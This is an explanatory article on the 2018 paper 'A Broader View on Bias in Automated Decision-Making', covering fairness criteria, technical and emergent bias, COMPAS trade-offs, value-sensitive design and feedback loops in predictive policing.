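# "A Broader View on Bias in Automated Decision-Making" (2018) by Roel Dobbe, Sarah Dean, Thomas Gilbert and Nitin Kohli

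## The paper and the three kinds of bias it distinguishes

Algorithmic bias is unfair or discriminatory treatment of people by computer systems, often along lines of race or sex. Banks, courts, employers and police forces use such systems to decide, or help decide, whom to lend to, release, hire or watch. Abeba Birhane, in her entry on algorithmic bias for the *Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science*, dates the academic field to the late 1990s. She links the topic's entry into public debate to journalism such as ProPublica's 2016 investigation of a program widely used in the United States to predict which offenders would reoffend.

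*A Broader View on Bias in Automated Decision-Making* (2018) is a short position paper on the sources of bias in automated decisions. Roel Dobbe and Sarah Dean, both engineers, wrote it with Thomas Gilbert, a scholar of rhetoric, and Nitin Kohli, an information scientist. All four worked at the University of California, Berkeley. They wrote it for the fifth Workshop on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency in Machine Learning (FAT/ML 2018), which met in Stockholm in July 2018 alongside one of the field's main conferences. The organisers allowed four pages plus a page of references and let authors publish the same work elsewhere. The paper contains no experiment. Its four writers say they don't have full answers, and they wanted to start an argument about how machine learning practitioners work.

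### How a lending model is built

Their argument is about the steps people take to build a decision system. For example, a bank may want to predict whether applicants will repay a loan. It has raw data on past applicants, such as application forms, account histories and addresses, which Dobbe and his co-authors call X. From these, someone selects or computes features, φ(X), for the model to use, such as income or the number of missed payments. The model, f, is a rule for turning features into a prediction. If the rule is a weighted sum, its parameters, θ, are the weights. The bank also has a label, Y, for each past applicant, which is 1 if they repaid the loan and 0 if they defaulted. In training, a computer adjusts θ until the model's outputs for past applicants match their labels as closely as possible.

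For a new applicant, the model then yields a score, say an 80% chance of repayment. The bank must still decide how high a score it requires to lend. Suppose a default costs the bank six times what a repaid loan earns it, an illustrative ratio from *Classification*, a chapter of the textbook on fairness and machine learning by Solon Barocas, Moritz Hardt and Arvind Narayanan. If p is the chance of repayment, lending pays when p is greater than 6 × (1 − p), that is, when p exceeds 6/7, or about 86%. The bank would therefore refuse the applicant with the 80% score. A bank with other costs, or a public lender with other aims, would set a different cutoff using the same model.

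Every such system makes two kinds of error. A false positive is a prediction of an outcome that does not occur, as when the bank approves an applicant who then defaults. A false negative is a failure to predict an outcome that does occur, as when the bank refuses an applicant who would have repaid. If the bank predicts default instead of repayment, the names swap, which Barocas and his co-authors call a frequent source of confusion. The base rate is the share of a group for whom the outcome is true. The invented figures below show two groups of 100 applicants with different base rates.

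| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Would repay (base rate) | 80 | 50 |
| Approved, would repay | 72 | 45 |
| Refused, would repay (false negatives) | 8 | 5 |
| Approved, would default (false positives) | 2 | 5 |
| Approved in total | 74 | 50 |

A fairness criterion is a statistical condition that a decision rule must meet across groups. One common criterion requires equal error rates, and this bank meets it: in both groups it refuses 10% of those who would repay and approves 10% of those who would default. Another requires equal selection rates, and the bank fails it, with 74% approved in group A and 50% in group B. The bank also fails a third, which requires approved applicants to be equally likely to repay in each group, because 97% of those approved in group A would repay and only 90% in group B. To equalize the selection rates, the bank would have to approve 24 more people in group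 B. Only five of the refused applicants there would repay, so at least 19 of the new loans would default and the error rates would no longer be equal. Barocas and colleagues prove that whenever base rates differ, equal error rates rule out equal selection rates for any model whose predictions carry information about the outcome, and rule out equally reliable approvals for any model that makes false positives.

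These criteria depend only on the counts in the table, which makes them easy to check but also limits them. A spiteful lender and a scrupulous lender in an unequal society could produce the same counts, and they would then get the same result under these criteria.

### What the fairness debate left out

In 2018 much of the discussion of these problems started from the training data. The first question in the workshop's call for papers was how to define, measure and deal with biases in training data sets, and the organisers promised particular attention to biased data. If loan officers once turned away good borrowers from group B, a model trained on their files will learn to do the same. Birhane reports that the slogan "bias in, bias out" has since become well known, and she calls the idea that data are solely to blame one of the field's persistent myths. Stinson (2022), in *Fuck the Algorithm*,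 quotes a prominent statement of that idea from 2020. After a program for sharpening blurred photographs turned a picture of Barack Obama into one of a white man, Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, said that "ML systems are biased when data is biased" and that the same system trained on pictures from Senegal would make everyone look African.

That diagnosis is right for some failures. *A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning* (Suresh and Guttag, 2019) describes a hypothetical engineer whose smile detector misses too many women's smiles. She collects more pictures of women, and the problem shrinks. Her colleague, who is building a model to rate job candidates, tries the same remedy, but it doesn't help. His labels are ratings from human assessors who marked women down, and more data of the same kind have the same bias. Both engineers could say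 that their data were biased, but neither could have worked out what to do from that description alone.

Dobbe and his co-authors had two complaints about the debate. One was that it dealt with people whom a system denies a loan or their freedom, and neglected how systems portray people. They took this distinction from "The Trouble with Bias", a keynote that the Microsoft researcher Kate Crawford had given at the field's largest conference the previous December. According to Gizmodo's report of the talk, *AI Professor Details Real-World Dangers of Algorithm Bias*, an allocative harm occurs when a system "allocates or withholds a certain opportunity or resource". A representational harm occurs when systems "reinforce the subordination of some groups along the lines of identity", whether or not anybody loses a resource. Crawford linked the two with an example from Latanya Sweeney, who had found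 in 2013 that searches for names common among Black Americans brought up advertisements for criminal background checks. Associating these names with crime is itself a representational harm, and it leads to an allocative harm if an employer looks up an applicant, sees the advertisement and hires someone else because of it.

The lending table shows why researchers came to focus on allocative harm. It counts every refused borrower but has no place for how a bank's advertisements depict group B. Suresh and Guttag likewise observe that, in formal work, researchers framed the mathematics around classification and decisions, and so addressed allocative harm. That focus leaves out a large class of systems. Katzman, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Taxonomizing and Measuring Representational Harms*, point out that image taggers and language systems seldom hand out resources, yet their outputs can change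 what people believe about a group, as when an image search for "doctor" returns mostly men. The gap in attention between the two harms has narrowed since 2018 but not closed. *Measuring What Matters* (2025), a review of measures used in AI ethics, connects 198 of them with allocative harm and 104 with representational harm, with some counted under both.

The other complaint was that the debate ignored how a system and the world affect each other once people act on the system's predictions. This is easy to ignore because the standard mathematics assumes, as Barocas and his co-authors acknowledge, that nothing anyone does on the basis of X can influence Y. They add that this assumption often fails in practice, since a school that learns a pupil may drop out will probably try to help, and the help changes the outcome the model predicted.

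How far the complaints apply to the workshop itself is debatable, because the same call for papers also asked who should decide what is fair and whether it is dangerous to turn fairness into a computational problem. Dobbe and his co-authors were arguing about emphasis, to an audience that had already begun to ask these questions.

### Friedman and Nissenbaum's framework

Dobbe, Dean, Gilbert and Kohli drew a wider vocabulary from *Bias in Computer Systems* (1996), in which Batya Friedman and Helen Nissenbaum examined programs from before the rise of machine learning. Friedman and Nissenbaum call a computer system biased if it systematically and unfairly discriminates against certain individuals or groups in favour of others. Discrimination is unfair if the system denies someone a good or an opportunity, or assigns an undesirable outcome, "on grounds that are unreasonable or inappropriate".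 By this definition, a credit program is biased if it marks people down for having ethnic surnames, but not if it turns down people who persistently fail to pay their bills.

Both conditions are necessary, and Friedman and Nissenbaum give a case for each. Suppose that a random glitch corrupts the credit record of an applicant who happens to have an ethnic surname, and the applicant is refused credit. The refusal is unfair, but the program is unreliable rather than biased, because the glitch could have struck anybody and a repeat would be no more likely to strike the same group. The other case is the American Patriot missile battery at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia, which failed to intercept an Iraqi Scud in the 1991 Gulf War. GAO's *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), a report by the auditors of the US Congress, traced the failure to a software fault that made the tracking calculation less accurate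 the longer the system ran, and the battery had run continuously for over 100 hours. The error was systematic and killed people, but Friedman and Nissenbaum don't count it as bias because it did not treat one group unfairly in favour of another.

A later case from Stinson illustrates the two conditions with a single procedure. In 2020, school boards in the Toronto area assigned pupils to online classes in alphabetical order, then ran short of teachers. Pupils whose surnames began with Z, most of them Chinese-Canadian, waited two extra weeks for lessons. Stinson had once supervised a university exam where the same ordering put about 80 students with Z surnames, almost all of them Asian, in one hall. That sorting was equally systematic, but it did no harm because it withheld nothing from the students, whose hall had the same desks and lighting as the others. The school case is also a problem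 for the view that bias is located in data, since the surnames were correct and there was no error to fix.

Applying the definition takes considerable judgment, because someone has to decide which grounds are reasonable. Calculations from the lending table can't establish whether the gap between 74 and 50 approvals is bias in this sense. That depends on why the base rates differ and what the bank may properly take into account.

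Friedman and Nissenbaum then sort bias by its source. Preexisting bias exists independently of the computer system and usually before it. It can be individual, as when a client or designer writes personal prejudice into the specification, or societal, when it comes from institutions or the wider culture. Their example is a program that advises on loans and counts an address in an "undesirable" neighbourhood against the applicant. This continues redlining, which lenders had practised by hand for decades.

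Technical bias arises from technical constraints and choices. Friedman and Nissenbaum list four origins: the limits of hardware and software, algorithms applied without regard to context, faulty random number generation, and attempts to put human concepts such as judgment into a form that computers can handle. Stinson calls the category a hodge-podge, with some justification. The main example is the airline reservation system. A travel agent's small screen could show only a few flights at a time, so the order of the list mattered a great deal. A ranking rule that regularly put some airlines on later screens was biased against them.

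The history of SABRE, the best-known such system, complicates the example. According to *Auditing Algorithms* (Sandvig, Hamilton and colleagues, 2014), staff at American Airlines, which owned SABRE, noticed that agents tended to pick the first flight listed, so the staff adjusted the ranking criteria to suit American's own flights. They called this "screen science". The airline's president, Robert Crandall, told Congress that preferential display was the competitive reason for building SABRE, and in 1984 regulators required reservation systems to disclose their ranking criteria on request. The motive in this case was preexisting bias, since the owner's interest was written into the specification, and the small screen made that bias effective.

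Emergent bias appears only when people use a system, typically some time after its design is finished. The system may be unable to incorporate new knowledge, or its users may differ in skills or values from those the designers expected. One example in Stinson's summary is written instructions given to people who cannot read. For another, suppose that the reservation system's ranking favours journeys that stay with one airline throughout. This does no systematic harm among national carriers with comparable networks. But once international airlines join, many of their passengers must change to another carrier for the domestic leg, so the same rule ranks those journeys lower.

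The legal article *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) says that emergent bias "almost perfectly captures" the risks of machine learning. That somewhat overstates how well the original category fits. In the airline case, the world changed for outside reasons and the program no longer suited it. Dobbe and his co-authors focus mainly on systems whose own decisions cause the change. This idea is narrower and, for a program that keeps learning from new data, more troubling.

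Real cases do not always fit one category. Street Bump was a smartphone app that detected potholes as people drove and reported them to the office that allocated road repairs. Wealthier districts had more smartphones and so reported more potholes. Stinson finds it hard to say whether this was preexisting bias, since wealth was already unequal; technical bias, since the app needed certain phones; or emergent bias, since the designers had misjudged who would use it. She takes this as a reason for a finer classification. This difficulty matters less for Dobbe and his co-authors, who need the three categories mostly as a reminder that a search for bias should not stop at the data.

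Dobbe and his colleagues accept that society's prejudices enter systems through training data, but write in the abstract that these systems are "also affected by technical and emergent biases". They reinterpret both for machine learning. Technical bias, they argue, is a problem of epistemology, the theory of knowledge, because it depends on what practitioners accept as a correct representation of people and as sufficient evidence for a decision, at each of four points in building a model. They treat emergent bias as a problem of dynamics, because a system's decisions change the conditions under which its next data are collected. For example, arrest records can send police patrols to districts where officers then record more arrests.

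## Technical bias: choices made in turning a problem into a model

Friedman and Nissenbaum gave four origins for technical bias. *A Broader View on Bias in Automated Decision-Making* takes up only one, the attempt to put human matters into a form that computers can handle. It divides this origin into four, following the order in which people build a model: they record data, choose features and a type of model, choose labels, and decide what the training should optimize.

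### Measurement bias and modeling bias

Measurement bias comes from the way people turn raw data, X, into values that a computer can read. The paper's example is Netflix, which replaced its one-to-five star ratings with likes. Stars form an ordinal scale, on which the order of the values matters but the distances between them do not. Likes form a nominal scale, which only sorts films into categories. A like is easier to give, but it doesn't distinguish a film the viewer enjoyed from one they loved, and this affects what Netflix recommends.

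This may not be bias in Friedman and Nissenbaum's sense, since a loss of detail need not be unfair to anyone. It could become unfair if groups used the scale differently. Suppose viewers in one country give three stars to a film they enjoyed and viewers in another give four. An engineer who converts old ratings by counting four stars or more as a like would then record that viewers in the first country dislike most of what they watch. Dobbe and his co-authors use "bias" for distortions whether or not they are unfair.

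*When is automated decision making legitimate?*, another chapter of the textbook by Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan, describes a case with higher stakes, in which software assessed whether sick people qualified for a caregiver paid by the state. One field asked about foot problems. An assessor entered "none" for an amputee who had no feet, which was correct but made the person look healthier than they were.

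Modeling bias comes from the choice of features, φ(X), and of a model class, f(·; θ), which is the general form of the model before training. Each feature is a proxy for something else. For example, a count of missed payments stands in for a borrower's reliability, so a practitioner should ask how well it measures reliability and why it predicts default. The model class then limits the patterns the model can represent with these features. Dobbe and his co-authors compare training to compression, because the model stores a complicated phenomenon in a finite set of parameters, and anything reconstructed from them is distorted.

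The distortion can fall on one group. A weighted sum, for example, gives a missed payment the same weight for everybody. If missed payments signal coming default for most borrowers but only the winter off-season for seasonal workers, the weight will mostly reflect the majority, and the model will underrate the seasonal workers. More data of the same kind won't help, because the formula can't represent the difference. Barabas, Dinakar and colleagues (2017), in *Interventions over Predictions*, report a similar criticism of the LSI-R, a tool for assessing offenders whose factors largely reflect theories about male offenders and ignore well-documented routes by which women come to commit crimes, such as childhood sexual abuse. A more complex model can represent more of these differences, but it is usually harder to explain to the people it is used to assess.

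### Label bias

Label bias arises when the recorded outcome, Y, differs systematically from what people want to know. The paper's example is the use of arrests as a measure of crime. In an invented case, two groups of 1,000 people each include 100 offenders. The police arrest 30 offenders in the first group and 60 in the second, where they patrol more. The true rate of offending is 10% in both groups, but the rates based on arrests are 3% and 6%. A model that fits these labels accurately will therefore estimate that members of the second group are twice as risky.

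The usual tests would not reveal this mistake, because developers normally test a model on records they held back from training, and those records have the same gap. Ten times as many records would only make the estimates of 3% and 6% more precise. To recover the true rate, developers would have to know that the police catch 30% of offenders in one group and 60% in the other, since 3% divided by 0.3 and 6% divided by 0.6 both give 10%. Arrest records don't show these shares, because a person who offended and got away looks the same in them as a person who never offended.

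### Optimization bias and the conflict between fairness criteria

Even with perfect labels, someone must choose which errors the model should avoid. In predicting reoffending, a false positive may imprison someone who would not have reoffended, and a false negative may release someone who goes on to commit a crime. Dobbe and his co-authors call the effects of such trade-offs optimization bias. They cite two mathematical results from 2016 on the conflict between equal error rates and equally reliable predictions, both prompted by ProPublica's investigation of COMPAS, a program that predicts reoffending.

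Chouldechova (2016), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, considered a tool that flags some defendants as high-risk. Let p be a group's base rate of reoffending. The false positive rate, FPR, is the share of non-reoffenders whom the tool flags, and the false negative rate, FNR, is the share of reoffenders whom it misses. The positive predictive value, PPV, is the share of flagged people who do reoffend. Then

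FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR).

This follows from arithmetic, so it holds for any tool. The table applies it to two invented groups of 1,000, both with a PPV of 0.8 and an FNR of 0.4.

| | Base rate 0.5 | Base rate 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffend | 500 | 200 |
| Reoffend, and the tool flags them (60%) | 300 | 120 |
| Do not reoffend | 500 | 800 |
| Do not reoffend, but the tool flags them | 75 | 30 |
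| False positive rate | 15% | 3.75% |

A flag is equally reliable in the two groups, and the tool misses the same share of reoffenders in each, but it wrongly flags non-reoffenders four times as often in the first group. The developers could lower that group's rate to 3.75% by flagging fewer people there, but at the same PPV the tool would catch only 75 of the 500 reoffenders and miss 85%. Keeping the FNR at 0.4 instead would require raising the PPV to about 94%. That would take better information about the first group, and a flag would then be more reliable in that group than in the second.

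In the COMPAS data that Chouldechova analysed, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended. The false positive rate was 45% for Black defendants and 23% for white defendants, and the false negative rates were 28% and 48% respectively. These figures imply that about 62% of the Black defendants and 59% of the white defendants whom the program rated high-risk reoffended. ProPublica could therefore show that error rates differed by race, while the program's defenders could show that a given score indicated a similar likelihood of reoffending for both races.

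Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a related theorem about three fairness conditions for risk scores. The first is calibration within groups, which means, for example, that 30% of the people in each group who get a score of 30% reoffend. The second is that reoffenders have the same average score in each group, and the third is that non-reoffenders do. All three can hold only if the groups have equal base rates or prediction is perfect, and they can hold approximately only if one of those is approximately true. The theorem applies however the scores are produced, so it covers a judge's estimates as well as a computer's.

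Dobbe and his co-authors summarize these results loosely as a trade-off between "equal prediction accuracy" and equal chances of false positives and false negatives. The theorems are about predictive value and calibration. Accuracy in the ordinary sense, the share of all predictions that are correct, need not conflict with equal error rates. A tool with false positive and false negative rates of 20% in both groups is right 80% of the time in each, whatever the base rates. With base rates of 0.5 and 0.2, however, its predictive value differs: 80% of the people flagged in the first group would reoffend, but only 50% in the second.

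The base rates in these theorems also depend on the labels. Kleinberg and his co-authors define recidivism as future arrest. In the example of the two groups with 100 offenders each, the true base rates are equal, so under the theorem a score could meet all three conditions. The conflict appears when the base rates are taken from the arrest records, where they are 3% and 6%. It may therefore come partly from differences in policing rather than differences between the groups.

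The formula also doesn't determine how bad each kind of error is. Chouldechova writes that fairness is "a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one", and points out that which error is worse depends on what happens to the people the tool flags. If a tool is meant to direct help to people at high risk, a false positive means that someone gets help they didn't need. If a flag instead added twelve months of detention, the COMPAS error rates would mean that Black defendants who did not reoffend were detained an average of 2.6 months longer than white defendants who did not reoffend.

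### Why these are questions of epistemology

Each of the four sources involves a choice that the data do not settle. Someone who trains a model on arrests has accepted, perhaps without noticing, that arrests are good enough evidence of crime, and someone who picks a cutoff has accepted a particular trade-off between wrongful detention and public danger. Dobbe and his co-authors call such questions epistemological because "they require justification and often value judgment".

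The word covers two different problems. Better evidence would correct a label that misstates how many people in a group committed crimes, but it would not establish how many wrongful detentions are worth accepting to prevent one assault. Dobbe, Gilbert and Mintz (2021) later made a similar distinction in *Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence*. They separate uncertainty about norms, which a system could in principle reduce by learning, from indeterminacy, where people have no agreed standard for it to learn.

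The strongest case in the 2018 paper is about a choice that precedes the other four: whether to treat a matter as a prediction problem at all. Dobbe and colleagues object that predicting crime makes people seem less autonomous, as if fated either to offend or to obey the law. They rely on Barabas and colleagues, who argue that the central ethical question about risk assessment in the courts is its purpose, and that the debate about bias and accuracy has obscured that question.

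Most of these tools use regression, which finds factors that predict rearrest whether or not they cause it. Barabas and her co-authors borrow an example of how this can mislead. Intensive policing may lead to both more rearrests and more resentment of the police. Resentment then predicts rearrest, but reducing resentment through therapy would not reduce rearrests, because the policing would continue. They propose using machine learning to find predictive factors, treating these as possible causes, and testing them by experiment where possible. In a randomized trial, researchers assign some people to a programme by chance and compare them with the rest. One such trial in Philadelphia found that light supervision of low-risk offenders in the community reduced new crime more than intensive supervision by law enforcement did.

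Barabas and her co-authors acknowledge that this programme has practical and ethical difficulties. A large survey found that only 16% of evaluations of interventions in US criminal justice used randomized experiments. Prisons are short of resources, and critics object to experimenting on vulnerable people. The reply is that medicine faced the same objections and developed rules for ethical trials. Label bias is a harder problem, and causal methods don't remove it. If a trial counts rearrests, closer supervision may increase them only because officers see more offences.

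A judge who must decide today whether to release someone relies on some forecast, stated or not. Chouldechova cites a large literature in which statistical tools tend to forecast better than professionals, and concludes that people should repair the tools rather than abandon them. Barabas and colleagues answer that even a bail decision is an intervention, so a tool should help the judge choose the conditions of release. That seems right, but the judge still has to make a forecast. Dobbe and colleagues concede that the proposal has "many challenges" but think it points in the right direction, towards models that help experts think rather than replace them.

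### The three proposals

For practitioners who neither want to ban machine learning nor dismiss its critics, *A Broader View on Bias in Automated Decision-Making* has three recommendations.

The first is fairness forensics, a term from Crawford's keynote. Under this approach, practitioners should keep an open record of biases and discuss them with experts in the field where the system will operate. In the arrest example, the developers would record that their labels are arrests, ask criminologists how much detection rates differ between the groups, and warn users not to read the scores as rates of offending.

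Practitioners should also acknowledge their positionality, which is how their background, training and social position affect what they notice and how they frame a problem. For example, an engineer whom the police have never stopped may not think to ask about detection rates. Dobbe et al. want practitioners to set aside time to look for such blind spots, to talk with the groups their systems affect, and to work out where they need other people's viewpoints.

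The last recommendation is value-sensitive design, a method Friedman helped found in the 1990s. Simon, Wong and Rieder (2020), in *Algorithmic bias and the Value Sensitive Design approach*, describe it as three kinds of investigation that designers repeat as they go. In a conceptual investigation, designers identify the values at stake and the people affected, including those who never use the system. In an empirical one, they use interviews, surveys and observation to learn how these people rank the values and whether their behaviour matches what they say. In a technical one, they examine which values a design favours, or build a design to favour chosen values. For a bail tool, the designers would consult defendants and their families as well as judges.

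### Who decides

After setting out the trade-off between errors, Dobbe and his co-authors ask "who gets to decide?" but don't answer the question in their recommendations. Interviews might well show that defendants most fear wrongful detention and that crime victims most fear wrongful release. The designers would then understand the conflict better, but they would still have to set a cutoff, and none of the three proposals gives them the authority to do so or specifies anyone else who has it.

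Gilbert and Mintz (2019) came closer to an answer, at least about responsibility, in *Epistemic Therapy for Bias in Automated Decision Making*. They start from the philosopher Tamar Gendler's idea of an alief, an automatic, emotional response that can contradict what a person believes. Someone may know that a glass walkway is safe and still be afraid to step on it. They focus on cases where a system's output clashes with its designers' moral instincts, as when a captioning program describes a woman on a snowboard as a man. They advise engineers to examine the clash and find its source in the data, the model or themselves before patching the program. They observe that one patch for the snowboard problem built in the assumption that everybody is either male or female.

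"A Broader View on Bias in Automated Decision-Making" assigns duties to each part of the process. Those who collect data should document their purposes and assumptions, and should publish the data so the people it describes can contest it. Those who train models should make them interpretable and let outside specialists challenge their assumptions. When these duties go unmet, responsibility passes from one group to the next and finally to the engineers who use the model, who are morally and "perhaps legally" responsible for any harm.

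This settles who is to blame, but an engineer can be answerable for a cutoff without having any right to set it on the public's behalf. The therapy also depends on somebody feeling uneasy. Engineers who already expect more crime in the second group will not be troubled by a score that doubles its risk. Gilbert and Mintz would train engineers to detect subtler clashes, but there is no clash to detect when the engineers share the prejudice in their data.

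*Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, Gilbert and Mintz, 2019) addresses the conflict of values directly. Its example is Rekognition, Amazon's face recognition service, which the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) used to compare members of Congress with a set of arrest photographs. Of the members it falsely matched, 40% were people of colour. Amazon replied that the ACLU had set the confidence threshold lower than the company recommended for such a use. Better measurement would not have ended this dispute over optimization bias, because the two sides disagreed about whose standard should apply. This first version of the paper gives developers and those who govern AI systems a duty to mediate between the parties.

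In the expanded version, Dobbe, Gilbert and Mintz say that developers should build channels through which affected people can object at every stage, rather than choose on their behalf. If dissent persists, the option of not building the system should remain open. This is a real advance on the 2018 paper, which offered reflection and consultation but no way for an affected group to stop a project. It is still incomplete, because they present the framework as conceptual and don't specify how much dissent should stop a project or who would enforce the stop. They do expect that success will require democratic oversight strong enough to constrain companies and governments.

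Arvind Narayanan, who co-wrote the textbook, argues that the decision does not belong to the profession. In *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, Narayanan (2025) discusses a 2016 investigation of Amazon's free same-day delivery, which found white residents more than twice as likely as Black residents to live in the areas it served. He thinks democratic politics should settle how far a company must make up for past injustice and who gets to decide. He also doubts that people can state their values in advance. Following the political scientist Charles Lindblom, he argues that administrators discover how much they value, say, speed against accuracy only by choosing between actual policies. This is a problem for any design method that begins with a list of values. Value-sensitive design partly avoids it by repeating its investigations, so designers can show people a working model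 with its error rates and ask about their values again.

### Whether the proposals work

The 2018 paper provides no way to measure whether its advice worked. Forensics is the easiest part to check, since an outsider could compare the record of known biases with the failures discovered later. It is much harder to say what would count as failed self-reflection, because a team could reflect sincerely for weeks and still release the same model.

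The closest evidence comes from practices that spread afterwards, and it is discouraging. Narayanan judges that the algorithmic fairness movement has been "only minimally effective" at preventing harm from automated decisions. Vendors of hiring products advertise that they have passed bias audits, but he knows of none that has let independent auditors check whether its product predicts job performance. When journalists tested one program that rates applicants on video, digitally adding a bookshelf to the background of a recording gave it a much higher score. Such a product could still pass a bias audit if applicants in each group were equally likely to have a bookshelf behind them.

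Narayanan's verdict rests on cases and his own experience, not a systematic count. It is also a stronger criticism of bias audits than of the forensic record that Dobbe and his colleagues wanted, which would have to include a reason why a bookshelf should predict anything. But it shows how easily companies can adopt only the part of a reform that demands the least of them. The partial successes Narayanan lists, such as Amazon's decision to scrap a résumé screener with a gender bias, came after public scrutiny or legal action, or the threat of it. The three proposals include no such pressure and rely on practitioners' goodwill.

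## Emergent bias: feedback loops and the case of predictive policing

*A Broader View on Bias in Automated Decision-Making* quotes Friedman's definition of emergent bias, which attributes the bias to changes around a finished program, but the paper's examples are feedback loops. One is predictive policing, which uses past crime records to decide where to send patrols. Another is recommendation systems built to hold people's attention, which may drift towards extreme material.

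The narrower meaning is useful in practice because the designers of a system that learns from its own results know in advance that there is a loop and can try to model it, whereas the designers of an airline reservation system could not have listed every way the market might change. But the narrower meaning leaves out cases without a loop. If one county builds a risk tool for its own defendants and sells it to another, the tool may fail there before any feedback has taken place.

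The paper's diagram of the feedback loop has two parts, a decision maker and an environment. The decision maker acts on the environment, observes the response and may update its model before acting again. In policing, the decision maker is the police department, which chooses where to send patrols or invest in social programmes, and the environment is a city and its people. The system under study thus includes the people who use a forecast. It is right to include them, since a forecast that officers ignore creates no loop.

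Dobbe and his co-authors follow Benjamin Recht, a machine learning researcher at Berkeley, in describing such systems as reinforcement learning or feedback control. In reinforcement learning, a program learns by acting and observing the results. In feedback control, engineers design devices that adjust their actions to what they measure, as a thermostat does. Both differ from ordinary training, which treats past records as fixed. *Designing Societally Beneficial Reinforcement Learning Systems*, from the Berkeley research centre CHAI, shows how far the effects can spread even with a "smart" thermostat. When the device changes the temperature, people may dress differently and other appliances may use more electricity, which in turn affects the temperature it measures.

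The comparison with reinforcement learning is imperfect because reinforcement learning programs usually try an unpromising action now and then, in case it turns out better than expected. A police department that always follows its forecasts doesn't do this, so it may never discover that a forecast was wrong.

### Learning from closed-loop data

Engineers have long dealt with feedback. In system identification, they use measurements to build a mathematical model of a system that changes over time, such as an aeroplane or a power grid, often so they can control it safely. Building the model is harder with closed-loop data, which are collected while a controller is already acting on the system.

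A heated room shows the difficulty. Suppose each hour of heating per day adds 2°C to the difference between the room and the air outside, and a thermostat holds the room at 20°C. When it is 0°C outside, the heater runs for ten hours, and when it is 10°C, it runs for five. The room is at 20°C on both days, so someone who had only the heating hours and the room temperatures would conclude that the heater does nothing. To find its effect, an engineer could also record the outdoor temperature, or occasionally override the thermostat and measure how the room temperature changes.

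Arrest records are closed-loop data too, because police make arrests where they patrol, and they decide where to patrol partly from earlier records. A department could override its controller by sending some patrols to random places. But Dobbe and his co-authors warn against applying engineering methods directly to societies, which are more complex than aircraft and respond more slowly. Societies depend on outside forces, such as the economy, that the model leaves out. A city also cannot experiment on its residents as freely as engineers can test a wing by shaking it on a rig.

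### The urn model

Their main evidence that feedback loops can do harm is a mathematical study of predictive policing. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) models one police officer who patrols one of two regions each day. An urn holds a red ball for each crime on record in region A and a black ball for each one in region B. A ball drawn at random each morning decides where the officer goes, and is then put back. If the officer finds a crime, another ball of the same colour is added. Crimes in the other region that day add no balls.

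Ensign and colleagues generously assume that an officer finds crime at the true local rate, so any lasting error comes from the feedback loop alone. They want each region's share of patrols to match its share of crime.

When the two crime rates are equal, each region should get half the patrols, but the urn settles on a random split that depends on the starting counts. (The split is a draw from a beta distribution with those counts as its parameters.) The more records the urn starts with, the less the split depends on chance and the more it depends on those records. If the urn starts with one ball of each colour, every split is equally likely, and region A could as easily end up with 90% of the patrols as with 50%. If it starts with 600 red balls and 200 black ones, region A will almost certainly end up with between 70% and 80%.

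Now suppose that the crime rate is 10% in region A and 11% in region B, so B should get 11/21 of the patrols, or about 52%. If B has 90% of the balls, it gets 90% of the patrols, and each patrol there is slightly more likely to find a crime than a patrol in A. The next new ball therefore goes to B 90.8% of the time, which tends to push B's share above 90%. The same happens from any starting point, and Ensign and colleagues prove that B's share eventually reaches 100%.

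The proof does not establish how long this takes, and with such a small gap the drift is very slow. By a rough calculation, an urn that started with 100 balls of each colour would need about three trillion black balls before B got 90% of the patrols. Over any realistic period, the starting records matter far more than the difference in crime. Dobbe and his co-authors write that loops can increase surveillance of some neighbourhoods "regardless of the true crime rate". That is a fair description of the first few decades, but in the very long run the urn always sends far too many patrols to the region with more crime.

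The drift is faster when the gap is wider and old records expire. Ensign and colleagues simulated such a case with data from Kristian Lum and William Isaac's 2016 study of drug policing in Oakland, California. Lum explains in HRDAG's *Predictive Policing Reinforces Police Bias* (2016) that the study was meant to show how such software may amplify existing biases. The region with the most police records had 609 incidents, the next had 379, and a third, picked at random, had 7. Estimates of drug use from public health data were much closer together, at 3.69, 2.82 and 2.36 incidents a day.

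By those estimates, the first region should get 56.7% of the patrols split between it and the second. Ensign and colleagues ran the urn 1,000 times, giving each ball a 1% chance of disappearing every round, and found that the first region's share went to 100%.

That figure applies to the urn. They also simulated PredPol, a commercial program based on a model of earthquake aftershocks, in which each recorded crime temporarily raises an area's predicted risk. In 300 one-year runs, the patrol shares varied wildly, more than the urn's did, and also failed to settle on the correct figure.

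### Correcting the record

To fix this, Ensign and colleagues propose that the system discard some of what police find, with a larger share discarded in regions where it sends them more often. The table applies this to 1,000 hypothetical days on which region A gets 90% of the patrols.

| | Region A | Region B |
|---|---|---|
| True crime rate | 10% | 11% |
| Days with a patrol | 900 | 100 |
| Crimes found | 90 | 11 |
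| Share of finds discarded | 90% | 10% |
| Crimes added to the record, on average | 9 | 9.9 |

The police found about eight times as many crimes in region A, but the additions to the record are in the ratio of 10 to 11, which matches the true rates. The department can correct closed-loop data this way because it knows how often its own system sent officers to each region, so it can remove that influence before the next round of training. Survey statisticians do much the same when they give less weight to the kinds of people they were more likely to interview. The correction only filters the input, so it doesn't require access to the software's inner workings. In the simulations, it brought both the urn and PredPol close to the correct shares, although PredPol's results remained noisy.

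The filter corrects for where police are sent, but label bias remains if officers detect a larger share of the crimes in one region than in another. Ensign and colleagues accept that their solution may not work when the crimes police discover don't follow the true crime rate. The filter also can't reveal anything about a region that police never patrol.

Crimes reported by residents weaken the effect because they enter the record regardless of where officers patrol. If these reports and the crimes discovered by police count equally, and residents report crime at the true rate, the formula in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* gives the first Oakland region about 60% of the patrols, close to the correct 56.7%. In the example with rates of 10% and 11%, region B gets 53.6% instead of the correct 52.4%. Some error remains because police still discover disproportionately more crime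 in the region with more patrols, but the allocation no longer runs away toward one region.

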